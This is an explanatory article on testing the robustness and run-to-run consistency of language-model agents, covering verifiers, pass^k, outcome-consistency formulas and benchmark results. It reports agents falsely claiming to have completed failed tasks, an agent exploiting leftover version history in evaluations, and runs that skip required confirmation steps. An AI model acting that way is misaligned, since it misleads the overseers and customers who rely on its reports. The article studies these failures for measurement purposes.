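# Robustness tests for language-model agents: repeated runs, padded context, duplicate and conflicting inputs, schema violations and concurrent load

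## What a robustness test for an agent consists of

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write code and search the web. A robustness test measures whether an agent still does its task correctly when an ordinary working condition changes. For example, the same task may repeat, the input may grow longer, two records may conflict, a tool may return damaged data, or many copies of the agent may run at once. All of these can happen without an attacker. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes consistency (a stable result when the same task repeats) from robustness (a stable result when the input or surroundings vary). Tests for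 both are built the same way.

### The agent loop

A language model can only take in and output text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, carries out actions such as opening a booking system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in its developer documentation how the two work together in a cycle. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The scaffold runs the tool and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call.

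Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* contains an example small enough to follow in full. A customer of a travel company writes that they have a booking coming up and would like a quiet room. In the company's records, the booking has an empty list of special requests and the customer's support ticket is open. The work might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the company's instructions, the tool list and the customer's message.
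2. The model outputs a question. The customer replies with a booking reference and a preference for a room away from elevators and ice machines.
3. The model outputs a call to a lookup tool, and the scaffold returns the booking record.
4. The model outputs a call that adds the preference to the booking. Once that result is back, it outputs another call that marks the ticket as solved.
5. The model outputs a closing message, which tells the customer that the request is on file and depends on availability. The loop ends.

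A run is one complete attempt of this kind from a fresh starting state. The run's trajectory, sometimes called a transcript or trace, is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

Several later tests depend on how the model takes in all this text. Models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a Claude token at roughly 3.5 characters of English, so a booking record of 7,000 characters takes up about 2,000 tokens. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models have windows of up to 1 million tokens, and each message and tool result stays in the window as the conversation continues. The hotel agent's fifth request to the model therefore includes nearly everything from the first four, and a long task can fill the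 window even if every step is short.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. It picks less likely tokens more often at higher temperatures. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, so testers can't rely on that setting to make runs repeat exactly. Some models no longer offer a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists its removal among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7.

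The last piece is the schema, which declares the fields, types and allowed values of a tool's input or output. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, every tool definition includes a name, a description and an input schema. The tool that changes a hotel booking might require the booking reference as text and the special requests as a list. A call that gives the requests as one long string would violate the schema, even if it looks sensible to a person.

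### The parts of a valid test

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a test suite for agents, defines a task as four items: a description, a starting state S₀, a set of tools, and a verifier v. The verifier takes the starting state and the final state S_f and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the hotel task, the starting state is the booking with its empty list and the open ticket. The verifier returns 1 if the quiet-room preference is on the booking and the ticket is solved with the right resolution code.

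An end-state check scores a run by the records it leaves behind. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used one for simulated customer service, comparing the database at the end of each conversation with a goal state that annotators had written. Microsoft does the comparison with a hash, a short value computed from the whole database. The run therefore also fails if the agent adds the preference correctly but then alters somebody else's booking, because any stray change produces a different hash.

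The tools have to stay fixed because the check means little if records can change in some other way. In Microsoft's setup, the agent can alter records only through the tools the task exposes, and the evaluator has a separate view of the same records. Tasks that involve a conversation also need a conversation partner. Microsoft uses a second language model, which plays the customer and gives out the booking reference only when the agent asks.

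Every run also needs a fresh environment. If the second run of the hotel task began with the records left by the first, the preference would already be on the booking and the ticket already solved, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts. Leftovers can also cause failures unrelated to the agent, as when a full disk or exhausted memory makes several runs fail together.

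As a general rule, Microsoft and Anthropic both advise against testing whether an agent took particular steps, such as looking up the booking before opening the ticket, because agents often reach the right result by a route the test's designer did not foresee. But an agent can also reach the right result while breaking procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It reports at least one breach of procedure, such as a missing confirmation, in 48 of them. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes. They used a language model to find them, then checked the 32 airline runs it had flagged for GPT-5 and confirmed 30. So where a step matters in itself, such as confirming a customer's identity before a change, the test needs a separate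 assertion for that step.

The verifier can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent made all the right changes and answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but it failed because the expected answer was 1628. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task that passes every check, to show that the task is solvable and that the checks accept a correct result.

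### Why a report of success is not evidence of success

Microsoft also describes a way the hotel run can fail that is hard to notice. The agent collects the reference, looks up the reservation and tells the customer that the request is on the booking, but the list of special requests is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation would pass the run.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim to have completed tasks they failed. Of 9,876 published τ²-bench trajectories from eight model families, 1,730 failed the end-state check. The agent's closing message claimed completion in 45% of failed airline runs, or about one in ten of all airline runs, and in 47% of failed retail runs. The share was only 3% for failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can also inspect the system's state. Advani suggests that this access may suppress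 false claims, but only as a hypothesis, because the data included just one such domain.

Newer agents have the same problem. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents that write code to control a robot, with 75 attempts each. The agents reported success on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. The rates were higher in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of its six text-based agents ended at least 99% of the altered runs with the action that marks a task as complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one of those runs, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order's status.

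Advani tested whether a second model could catch these cases by reading the trajectory, using five judge models with several prompts. The score was the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of completion. They were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83, which suggests that the text holds some signal. But when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. In a test, the evaluator owns the database and can look up whether a run succeeded, so there seems little reason to infer it from the text.

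### One changed condition, compared with a baseline

Every robustness test for agents has the same basic form. The tester runs a set of tasks under normal conditions (the baseline condition), changes one condition, runs the same tasks again, and compares the two success rates. The tester needs to run each task repeatedly under both conditions, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next even when nothing has changed.

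Changing only one condition is hard because other parts of the setup can shift unnoticed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that computing resources alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources. A team that ran its baseline on a large server and its stress test on a small one could measure a drop of that size even if the stress had no effect. The baseline and the stress test have to use the same model version, scaffold, tools, time limits and hardware.

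The usual summary is the retained-accuracy ratio, accuracy under stress divided by baseline accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cap it at 1:

R = min(accuracy under stress ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of baseline runs and 60% of stressed runs has a ratio of 0.75, meaning its success rate under stress is three-quarters of its baseline rate.

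The ratio should appear next to the baseline score, because it is easy to misread alone. An agent that falls from 40% to 38% has a ratio of 0.95 and one that falls from 90% to 81% has a ratio of 0.90, yet most people would rather have the second. Capping the ratio at 1 can also make a harmless stress look harmful. If a stress has no effect, chance will put the measured ratio slightly above 1 about as often as slightly below it. The cap lowers only the values above 1, so the average over many such tests comes out slightly under 1 and looks like a small loss.

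Scoring runs by the agent's own reports can inflate the ratio. If the agent that falls from 80% to 60% claims success in 45% of its failures, as in the airline runs, its reported success rate would be 89% at baseline and 78% under stress. The ratio would then be 0.88 instead of 0.75. This hides about half of the real loss, because stress produces more failures and the agent reports a share of them as successes.

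### What the correct result is when the input changes

Some stresses leave the correct outcome unchanged, while others change what the agent should do. If the hotel task is run again, or pages of unrelated booking history are placed before the request, the agent should still leave the records in the same final state. But if the customer's messages contain two incompatible requests and nothing indicates which one holds, the agent should leave the booking alone and ask.

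| Stress | Change to the hotel task | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | None; the task runs again from fresh records | Preference on the booking, ticket solved |
| Context padding | Unrelated booking histories come before the request | The same |
| Harmless duplicate | The lookup tool returns the same record twice | The same, with the preference entered once |
| Concurrent load | Fifty runs proceed at once, each with its own records | The same |
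| Unresolvable conflict | One message asks for a room far from the elevator, another for a room beside it | Booking unchanged, ticket open, a question to the customer |
| Invalid data | The lookup tool returns a record with no reference number, on every attempt | Booking unchanged, ticket open, a report of the fault |

Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. It states how a program's output should respond to a known change in its input. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines it formally as a property that links two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ of an algorithm f with the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces metamorphic testing to a researcher named Chen and explains that it is useful because the right output for a given input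 is often unknown or takes too much work to find. For example, a tester may be unsure whether a review counts as positive or neutral, but can still check that the label stays the same when one word is swapped for a synonym, as it should.

For agents, Gupta applies the relation to the end state and ignores the wording of the reply. With padded context, the hotel agent may phrase its answer differently or call its tools in another order and still satisfy the relation, as long as the records come out the same. This saves labor because every padded or duplicated version of the hotel task keeps the original's verified goal state, so one checked task can yield dozens of stressed ones.

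For an agent, the relation should be loosened to require only that the success rate over many runs stays the same. In ordinary software, one pair of runs that breaks the relation exposes a bug. But an agent may fail the padded task and then fail the unpadded one on the next attempt, so a single broken pair proves little.

When the correct behavior changes, the tester has to write a new goal state, and the retained-accuracy ratio is no longer a good summary. An agent that never alters any record and answers every request with a question would score zero on the ordinary hotel task but could score 100% on the unresolvable conflict. Anthropic encountered a similar problem with web search, where tests that reward searching can produce a model that searches for almost everything. It advises including both cases where the behavior should occur and cases where it should not. For conflicts, that means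 pairing each unresolvable case with one the agent can resolve, such as one where the customer's later message plainly corrects the earlier one, and reporting the two rates separately.

### What a single-run average leaves out

Most published results for agents involve no comparison of this kind. They give one success rate, from one run of each task in one fixed environment. This number estimates pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues describe task success as the most common measure in the field. The practice partly carries over from tests of earlier language models, which mostly consisted of one prompt and one graded response. Running every agent task ten times also costs about ten times as much as running it once. A single average makes models easy to rank and gives developers what Rabanser and colleagues call "a clean optimization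 target".

A badly formatted answer and a deleted file lower the average success rate by the same amount. The average also doesn't show what would happen if a tool timed out or the customer worded the request differently, and it can be the same for two agents that would be very different to work with. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task in every run. Both score about 60%. An operator can route the 40 tasks the first agent fails to a human, but has no such remedy for the second, and running each task only once would not reveal which agent the operator has.

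## Measuring agreement across repeated runs

Repeated runs can distinguish the two agents that both score 60%. If a tester runs each of the 100 tasks 20 times, the agent with the fixed set of successes will pass the same 60 tasks every time and never pass the other 40. The agent with a 60% chance on every task will almost certainly pass every task at least once but no task all 20 times, because its chance of passing all 20 runs of any given task is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%.

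### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Two measures capture what pass@1 leaves out. For a single task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Testers average both over the tasks, as they do with pass@1. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. Pass^k suits customer service, where many people bring the same request and each needs the agent to get it right.

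pass@k suits work in which something outside the agent can pick out the successful run. A programmer might ask for ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. For the hotel agent, pass@k is less useful. A failed first attempt may already have changed the wrong booking, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of which attempt worked.

A tester doesn't know a task's true success probability, p, and has to estimate these measures from m runs, of which c succeeded. Using c/m in place of p gives estimates of pass^2 that are too high on average. With 4 successes in 5 runs, for example, the estimate would be 0.8², or 0.64. The errors in c/m average out to zero, but squaring enlarges the upward errors more than the downward ones.

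Counting groups of runs avoids the problem. Five runs contain ten different pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six of the pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.6. In general:

pass@1 = c ÷ m

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the runs are independent. Any k of the m runs then all succeed with probability pᵏ, and averaging over every group of k keeps the expected value at pᵏ. The formulas only work when k is no larger than m, so five runs can't provide an unbiased estimate of pass^10.

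The table applies them to four invented tasks with five runs each.

| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.425 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When k equals the number of runs, here five, every task scores either 0 or 1, because five runs contain only one group of five. The estimate is still unbiased but coarse, so one more success on task B would have raised its pass^5 from 0 to 1.

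### ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft applied these measures in ThinkingBox-Bench, which it built with the data company Toloka. The benchmark has 507 tasks set in five fictional organizations. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task, about 122,000 runs in all, and scored the runs mainly by the records they left behind. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage, with the domain scores rounded.

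| Model | Retail | Auto insurance | Travel | Online bank | Consulting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 63 | 68 | 65 | 55 | 65.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 58 | 60 | 54 | 51 | 58.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70 | 22 | 54 | 51 | 34 | 46.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 30 | 43 | 45 | 31 | 43.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 | 15 | 29 | 38 | 34 | 37.91 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54 | 25 | 40 | 34 | 37 | 37.66 |
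| GLM-5.1 | 59 | 26 | 35 | 13 | 34 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43 | 29 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 32.94 |
| o3-pro | 38 | 3 | 24 | 24 | 15 | 20.60 |
| Grok-4.3 | 44 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 10 | 14.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5.41 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4.66 |

Success depends heavily on the domain. Claude Opus 4.6 came within two percentage points of GPT-5.4 on retail tasks but passed only 15% of its auto insurance runs. In Microsoft's figures, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were above 50% in every domain, although Microsoft writes in its commentary that only GPT-5.4 was.

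Microsoft also published pass@20 and pass^20 for three of the models. Each task ran exactly 20 times, so the percentages convert directly into numbers of tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% | 128 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% | 70 | 152 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% | 16 | 80 |

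Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 are almost tied on pass@1, but Opus passed 70 tasks on every run and Kimi passed only 16. Kimi, however, solved 427 tasks at least once, 72 more than Opus. A company that can check each result and safely retry would get more from Kimi. One that wants the agent to handle some kinds of request unattended would do better with Opus, if it can identify in advance which requests Opus handles reliably.

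Microsoft assigned each failed run to one main category of failure. On average, 77.5% were tool-use failures, in which a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. In another 12.1%, the agent changed a record but chose the wrong record, value or policy. In 7.9%, the final response was incomplete, contradictory or premature. In the remaining 2.5%, the agent looked things up but never attempted the required change.

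The large share of tool failures may help explain why so many tasks have mixed results. The hotel agent could pass one run and fail another only because it mistyped the booking reference the second time and didn't try again. The published breakdown isn't enough to confirm this, because it combines failures on tasks that a model usually passes with failures on tasks that it never passes.

### Why pass^k is not the average success rate raised to the power k

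GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 of 507 tasks. If it had a 65.36% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 runs of a task with probability 0.6536²⁰, or about 0.02%, and the expected number of tasks with a perfect record would be 0.1.

The calculation underestimates pass^k because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always passes one task and passes another 30% of the time, its average success rate is 65%, and 0.65²⁰ is again about 0.02%. But its pass^20 is 50%, because it passes the first task in all 20 runs. By Jensen's inequality, raising each task's success rate to the power k and then averaging always gives at least as much as averaging first, and the two results are equal only if every task is equally hard.

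GPT-5.4's results show this spread. It passed 128 tasks in every run and failed 45 in every run. To reach its overall rate of 65.36%, it must have passed about 61% of its runs on the other 334 tasks. The shortcut also fails for pass@k, predicting a pass@20 of practically 100% when GPT-5.4 reached 91.12%.

An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task still has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, so a perfect record over 20 runs doesn't mean it will always succeed. Some of the 128 tasks probably have perfect records despite a true success rate below 100%, and more runs would expose failures on them.

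### Outcome consistency and its correction

pass^k gives credit only for repeated success. Outcome consistency is a different measure, which counts repeated failure as agreement too. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, used it in their study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested the models on two sets of tasks. One was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, left after they excluded 24 that contained errors. The other was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They describe running each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, but results still varied from run to run.

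If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, its outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1. A 4–1 split gives 0.36 whichever outcome is in the majority, and a 3–2 split gives 0.04. The scale is harsher than it may look. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, two runs of it agree 68% of the time, but 80% corresponds to a score of only 0.36.

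The preprint of the study used a different formula, and several readers noticed that it did not work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results website, explains the error. The original formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. For the numerator it used the sample variance, which statisticians inflate slightly to estimate the spread of a larger population. With 4 successes in 5 runs, the steps are:

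1. The variance actually observed is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. The sample variance multiplies this by 5/4, which gives 0.20.
3. The largest variance possible at a success rate of 0.8 is 0.16.
4. The score is 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which the formula clipped to 0.

Every mixed result gives the same value of −0.25, so a task with four successes scores no better than one with three. The preprint's measure is in effect the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

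The corrected formula divides the observed variance of 0.16 by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have at any success rate. The score becomes 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. The Princeton team stresses the new numerator in its explanation, but the new denominator matters just as much, because with the old one the ratio would be exactly 1 for every mixed task and the score would still be 0.

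Some scores on the website appear to predate the correction. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with outcome scores from 0.31 to 0.77. Each score matches a whole number of tasks out of 26, as expected if the formula counts the tasks on which every run had the same outcome. Newer scores will be higher than these at least partly because the formula changed.

The corrected score also depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent's success on each run of a task is a coin flip. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five results, 2 are unanimous and score 1, 10 split 4–1 and score 0.36, and 20 split 3–2 and score 0.04. The average score is 0.2, even though an agent could hardly be less consistent. For K runs the average is 1/K, so the same agent averages 0.33 with three runs and 0.05 with twenty.

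Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each would make 130, and no whole number out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The tracker seems to have used three runs for this result, so the score expected from pure chance would be a third, rather than the fifth expected with five runs.

The Princeton team chose the observed variance because it wanted to describe the runs it had, not estimate a wider population. A tester who needs to compare scores from different numbers of runs can convert a score S to (K × S − 1) ÷ (K − 1), where K is the number of runs. The converted score averages 0 for a coin flip, and a 4–1 split scores 0.2. Individual tasks can have negative scores, which the tester should keep because clipping them at 0 would push the average up again.

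### Whether the measure is independent of capability

Outcome consistency is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. On a single task, the score depends only on the success rate. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50% and then to 80%, its score drops from 0.36 to 0, which looks like a complete loss of consistency, and then returns to 0.36.

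Over many tasks, an agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0, if it passes each task in half of its runs, to 1, if it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. The lowest possible score for an agent with average accuracy a is (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. An agent with very high or very low accuracy therefore gets a high score however its successes are distributed across tasks.

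The latest results on the tracker fit this pattern. The four most accurate of its 15 agents, at 75% to 80%, have outcome scores from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, so on this measure it looks far more consistent than an agent at 50.3%, which scores 0.55. Much of that gap comes from the floor, which is 0.44 for the less accurate agent and 0 for the other. As a share of the distance between the floor and 1, their scores are 0.64 and 0.55, which reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.09.

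This affects one of the study's findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but smaller models also fail more tasks outright, and repeated failure raises the score. The paper gives a similar explanation for why some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

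Outcome consistency can also stay nearly the same while a model improves. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for that model. GPT-5.5 reached 79.5% and 0.829. If both models had three runs per task, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 gave the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21. On the same assumption, GPT-5.2 passed only 12 or 13 tasks every time and GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19, so pass^3 was just under half for GPT-5.2 and about 70% for GPT-5.5.

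The study's main result is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. The score has risen moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Some of the slow rise reflects a real lack of progress. However, consistent failure also raises the score, so it rises slowly when an agent begins to pass consistently on tasks it used to fail every time, as the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 results show.

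Accuracy still can't substitute for measuring consistency. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the two would coincide only if agents were perfectly accurate, and Opus and Kimi differ widely in consistency despite having equal accuracy. The practical remedy is to publish pass@1 and pass^k next to the outcome score, so that readers can see which kind of agreement the score reflects.

### Trajectories and resources

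Two successful runs can take different routes. The Princeton study compares routes in two ways, and measures variation in cost separately.

The first comparison is of the mix of actions. For each run, the study calculates what share of the actions belongs to each type, such as looking up a booking or sending a message. It then measures how far apart two runs are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average, the divergence is

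JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. Distribution consistency is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

The second comparison covers the order of the actions. It divides the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's list of actions into the other's, by the length of the longer list. Sequence consistency is 1 minus the average of this ratio.

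Suppose the hotel agent looks up the booking, looks up the ticket, changes the booking and closes the ticket. On the next run it looks up the ticket before the booking but otherwise keeps the same order, and the customer gets the same result. The mix of actions is identical, so distribution consistency is 1. Turning one list of four actions into the other takes two substitutions, so sequence consistency is 0.5.

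Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. For each of these, the study divides the standard deviation over repeated runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, or CV. The score is

exp(−average CV)

and the study includes only successful runs, so that failures which stop early don't look like savings. GPT-5.5's score of 0.840 on the airline tasks corresponds to a typical variation of about 17% around the mean.

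Across the tracker's 15 agents, distribution consistency ranges from 0.77 to 0.90, sequence consistency from 0.58 to 0.78 and resource consistency from 0.68 to 0.81. Every agent scores higher on the mix of actions than on their order. Princeton calls this a "what but not when" pattern and interprets it as a sign that agents need more stable planning.

However, the direction of that gap follows from the formulas. Turning one run into another takes edits if they differ in either the mix or the order of their actions, but only a difference in the mix lowers distribution consistency. Sequence consistency can therefore never exceed distribution consistency, and every agent, even one that plans well, will show this gap unless its runs are identical. Only the size of the gap is evidence about planning, and it ranges from 0.09 for one of the most accurate agents to 0.19 for the least accurate.

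### When varied trajectories are harmless

The hotel agent's two routes differ only in the order of two lookups, which can't affect the end state because lookups don't alter any records. Swapping a lookup with a change to a record can affect the end state, and it can also break procedure, for example if the identity check comes after the change. Variation is also harmful if it makes costs hard to predict or if somebody has to audit the runs. For open-ended work such as brainstorming, variation may be an advantage, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score in such cases.

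*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested which kinds of variation are associated with failure, using 1,140 trajectories from six models on 19 tasks that required several tool calls. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the values they passed to them (the arguments). Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, with a difference of 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. Variation in the arguments had no significant relationship with success, and the paper calls it benign.

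That conclusion calls for caution because 19 tasks is a small sample and some arguments matter more than others. Rewording a search query may still find the same page, but changing a booking reference identifies a different customer. A tester can accept variation in free-text arguments but require exact agreement on identifiers, amounts and dates.

Variation in the route can also be a warning sign of wrong answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one source. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different routes per question over the ten runs. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two routes, but only 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more.

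Hard questions could explain this result, since they may produce both more routes and more errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* therefore compared questions of similar difficulty. Among easy questions, accuracy was still higher on those with consistent runs, by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5. The difference disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model, probably because it answered over 90% of the easy questions correctly whether or not its runs were consistent. As a detector of failures, consistency scored between 0.62 and 0.78 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Measuring it also requires several runs of every question, which few operators would pay for outside a test.

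### Why agreement is not correctness

An agent may misunderstand a task the same way in every run, and a monitor that looks for disagreement between runs would miss the error. Suppose the hotel agent takes "quiet room" to mean a room on a high floor and writes that on the booking in all five runs. Its outcome consistency is 1 and its routes may be identical, but every run is wrong. The same thing happens when a coding agent misreads a bug report and submits five similar patches that all fail the project's tests.

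GPT-5.4 never passed 45 of the tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, yet each of them scores the maximum of 1 for outcome consistency, the same as a task it always passed. The Princeton tracker's combined consistency score, which averages the outcome, trajectory and resource measures, has the same weakness. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 on it, and one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.72. Mehta also found models that followed a consistent route and committed to a wrong answer, and judged about 70% of the apparent cases to be genuine.

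Consistency across different tasks can mislead in the same way. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that repeats its behavior on one task from an agent that uses the same general strategy on many. An agent can behave consistently each time it repeats a task and still approach different tasks differently. But the paper notes that an agent that fails the same way on every task is perfectly consistent but unreliable, and it recommends reading the measure only alongside success.

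If an agent passes a task on some runs and fails it on others, retries with an independent check can help. If it fails every time for the same reason, retrying wastes money, and a majority vote among its answers will select a wrong one. The team then has to change the instructions, the tools or the model, or give the task to a person. A team can tell these cases apart by running the task several times, but only if it knows the correct result.

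### Comparing free-text answers

When an agent changes records, a program can compare the end states of two runs exactly. Many agents return only text, which is harder to compare because two correct answers may share few words. GAIA mostly avoids this problem by asking for short factual answers, which it compares with the expected answer after removing formatting differences.

The Princeton tracker describes outcome consistency as a test of whether an agent returns the same final response every time, but its formula uses only whether each run succeeded or failed. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to the same question scores 1 because all five runs fail. To measure agreement on the answers, a tester can calculate the share of pairs of runs whose answers match. If three of five runs answer $708, one answers $402 and one answers $306, then three of the ten pairs match and the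 agreement rate is 0.3. The tester can calculate this rate without an answer key, but should report it alongside the success rate, which requires one.

Deciding when two answers match is the hard part. Requiring identical text is too strict, since "Paris" and "Paris, France" would count as a disagreement. A common alternative is token F1, which measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the first answer's words that appear in the second, and the share of the second answer's words that appear in the first. For "Paris" and "Paris, France", these are 1 and ½, so the F1 is 0.67. If the tester counts anything above 0.5 as a match, the two answers agree.

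But word overlap doesn't measure meaning. "The refund is approved" and "The refund is not approved" contradict each other, yet they have four words in common and an F1 of 0.89. The two answers about Paris differ harmlessly and score well below that, so any threshold that counts them as agreeing also counts the refund answers as agreeing.

Comparing answers is safer after reducing each one to the facts that matter. For a refund, these might be the decision, the amount and the date, which a program can compare exactly if the agent returns them in separate fields. Where the meaning depends on the wording, a second model can answer a narrow question about each reply. Microsoft does this for the quiet-room task, where the customer needs to know that the preference depends on availability. The judge model is asked only whether the reply includes that warning, yes or no, and the database check covers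 everything else. The judge's answers can also vary between runs, so a tester should first give it the same reply several times. Otherwise, some of the measured disagreement may come from the judge rather than the agent.

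## Why identical runs give different results

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even if the tester changed nothing. The software may have picked a different token at random, or the server may have rounded its arithmetic differently. A tool may have returned a different result, a simulated customer may have worded a message another way, or the provider may have updated the model.

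### Random sampling

At any temperature above zero, the software sometimes picks a less likely token. Suppose the hotel agent's model gives its preferred token a 99% probability at each of 100 steps, about the length of a short paragraph. The software will pick the preferred token every time in only 37% of runs, so two runs will usually differ.

Differences between identical runs can matter. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated identical runs of clinical agents and found that their actions and outcomes varied more at higher temperatures. In one condition, at least one value differed between runs in 28 of the 43 groups that placed orders. The medication differed in five groups and the dose in three.

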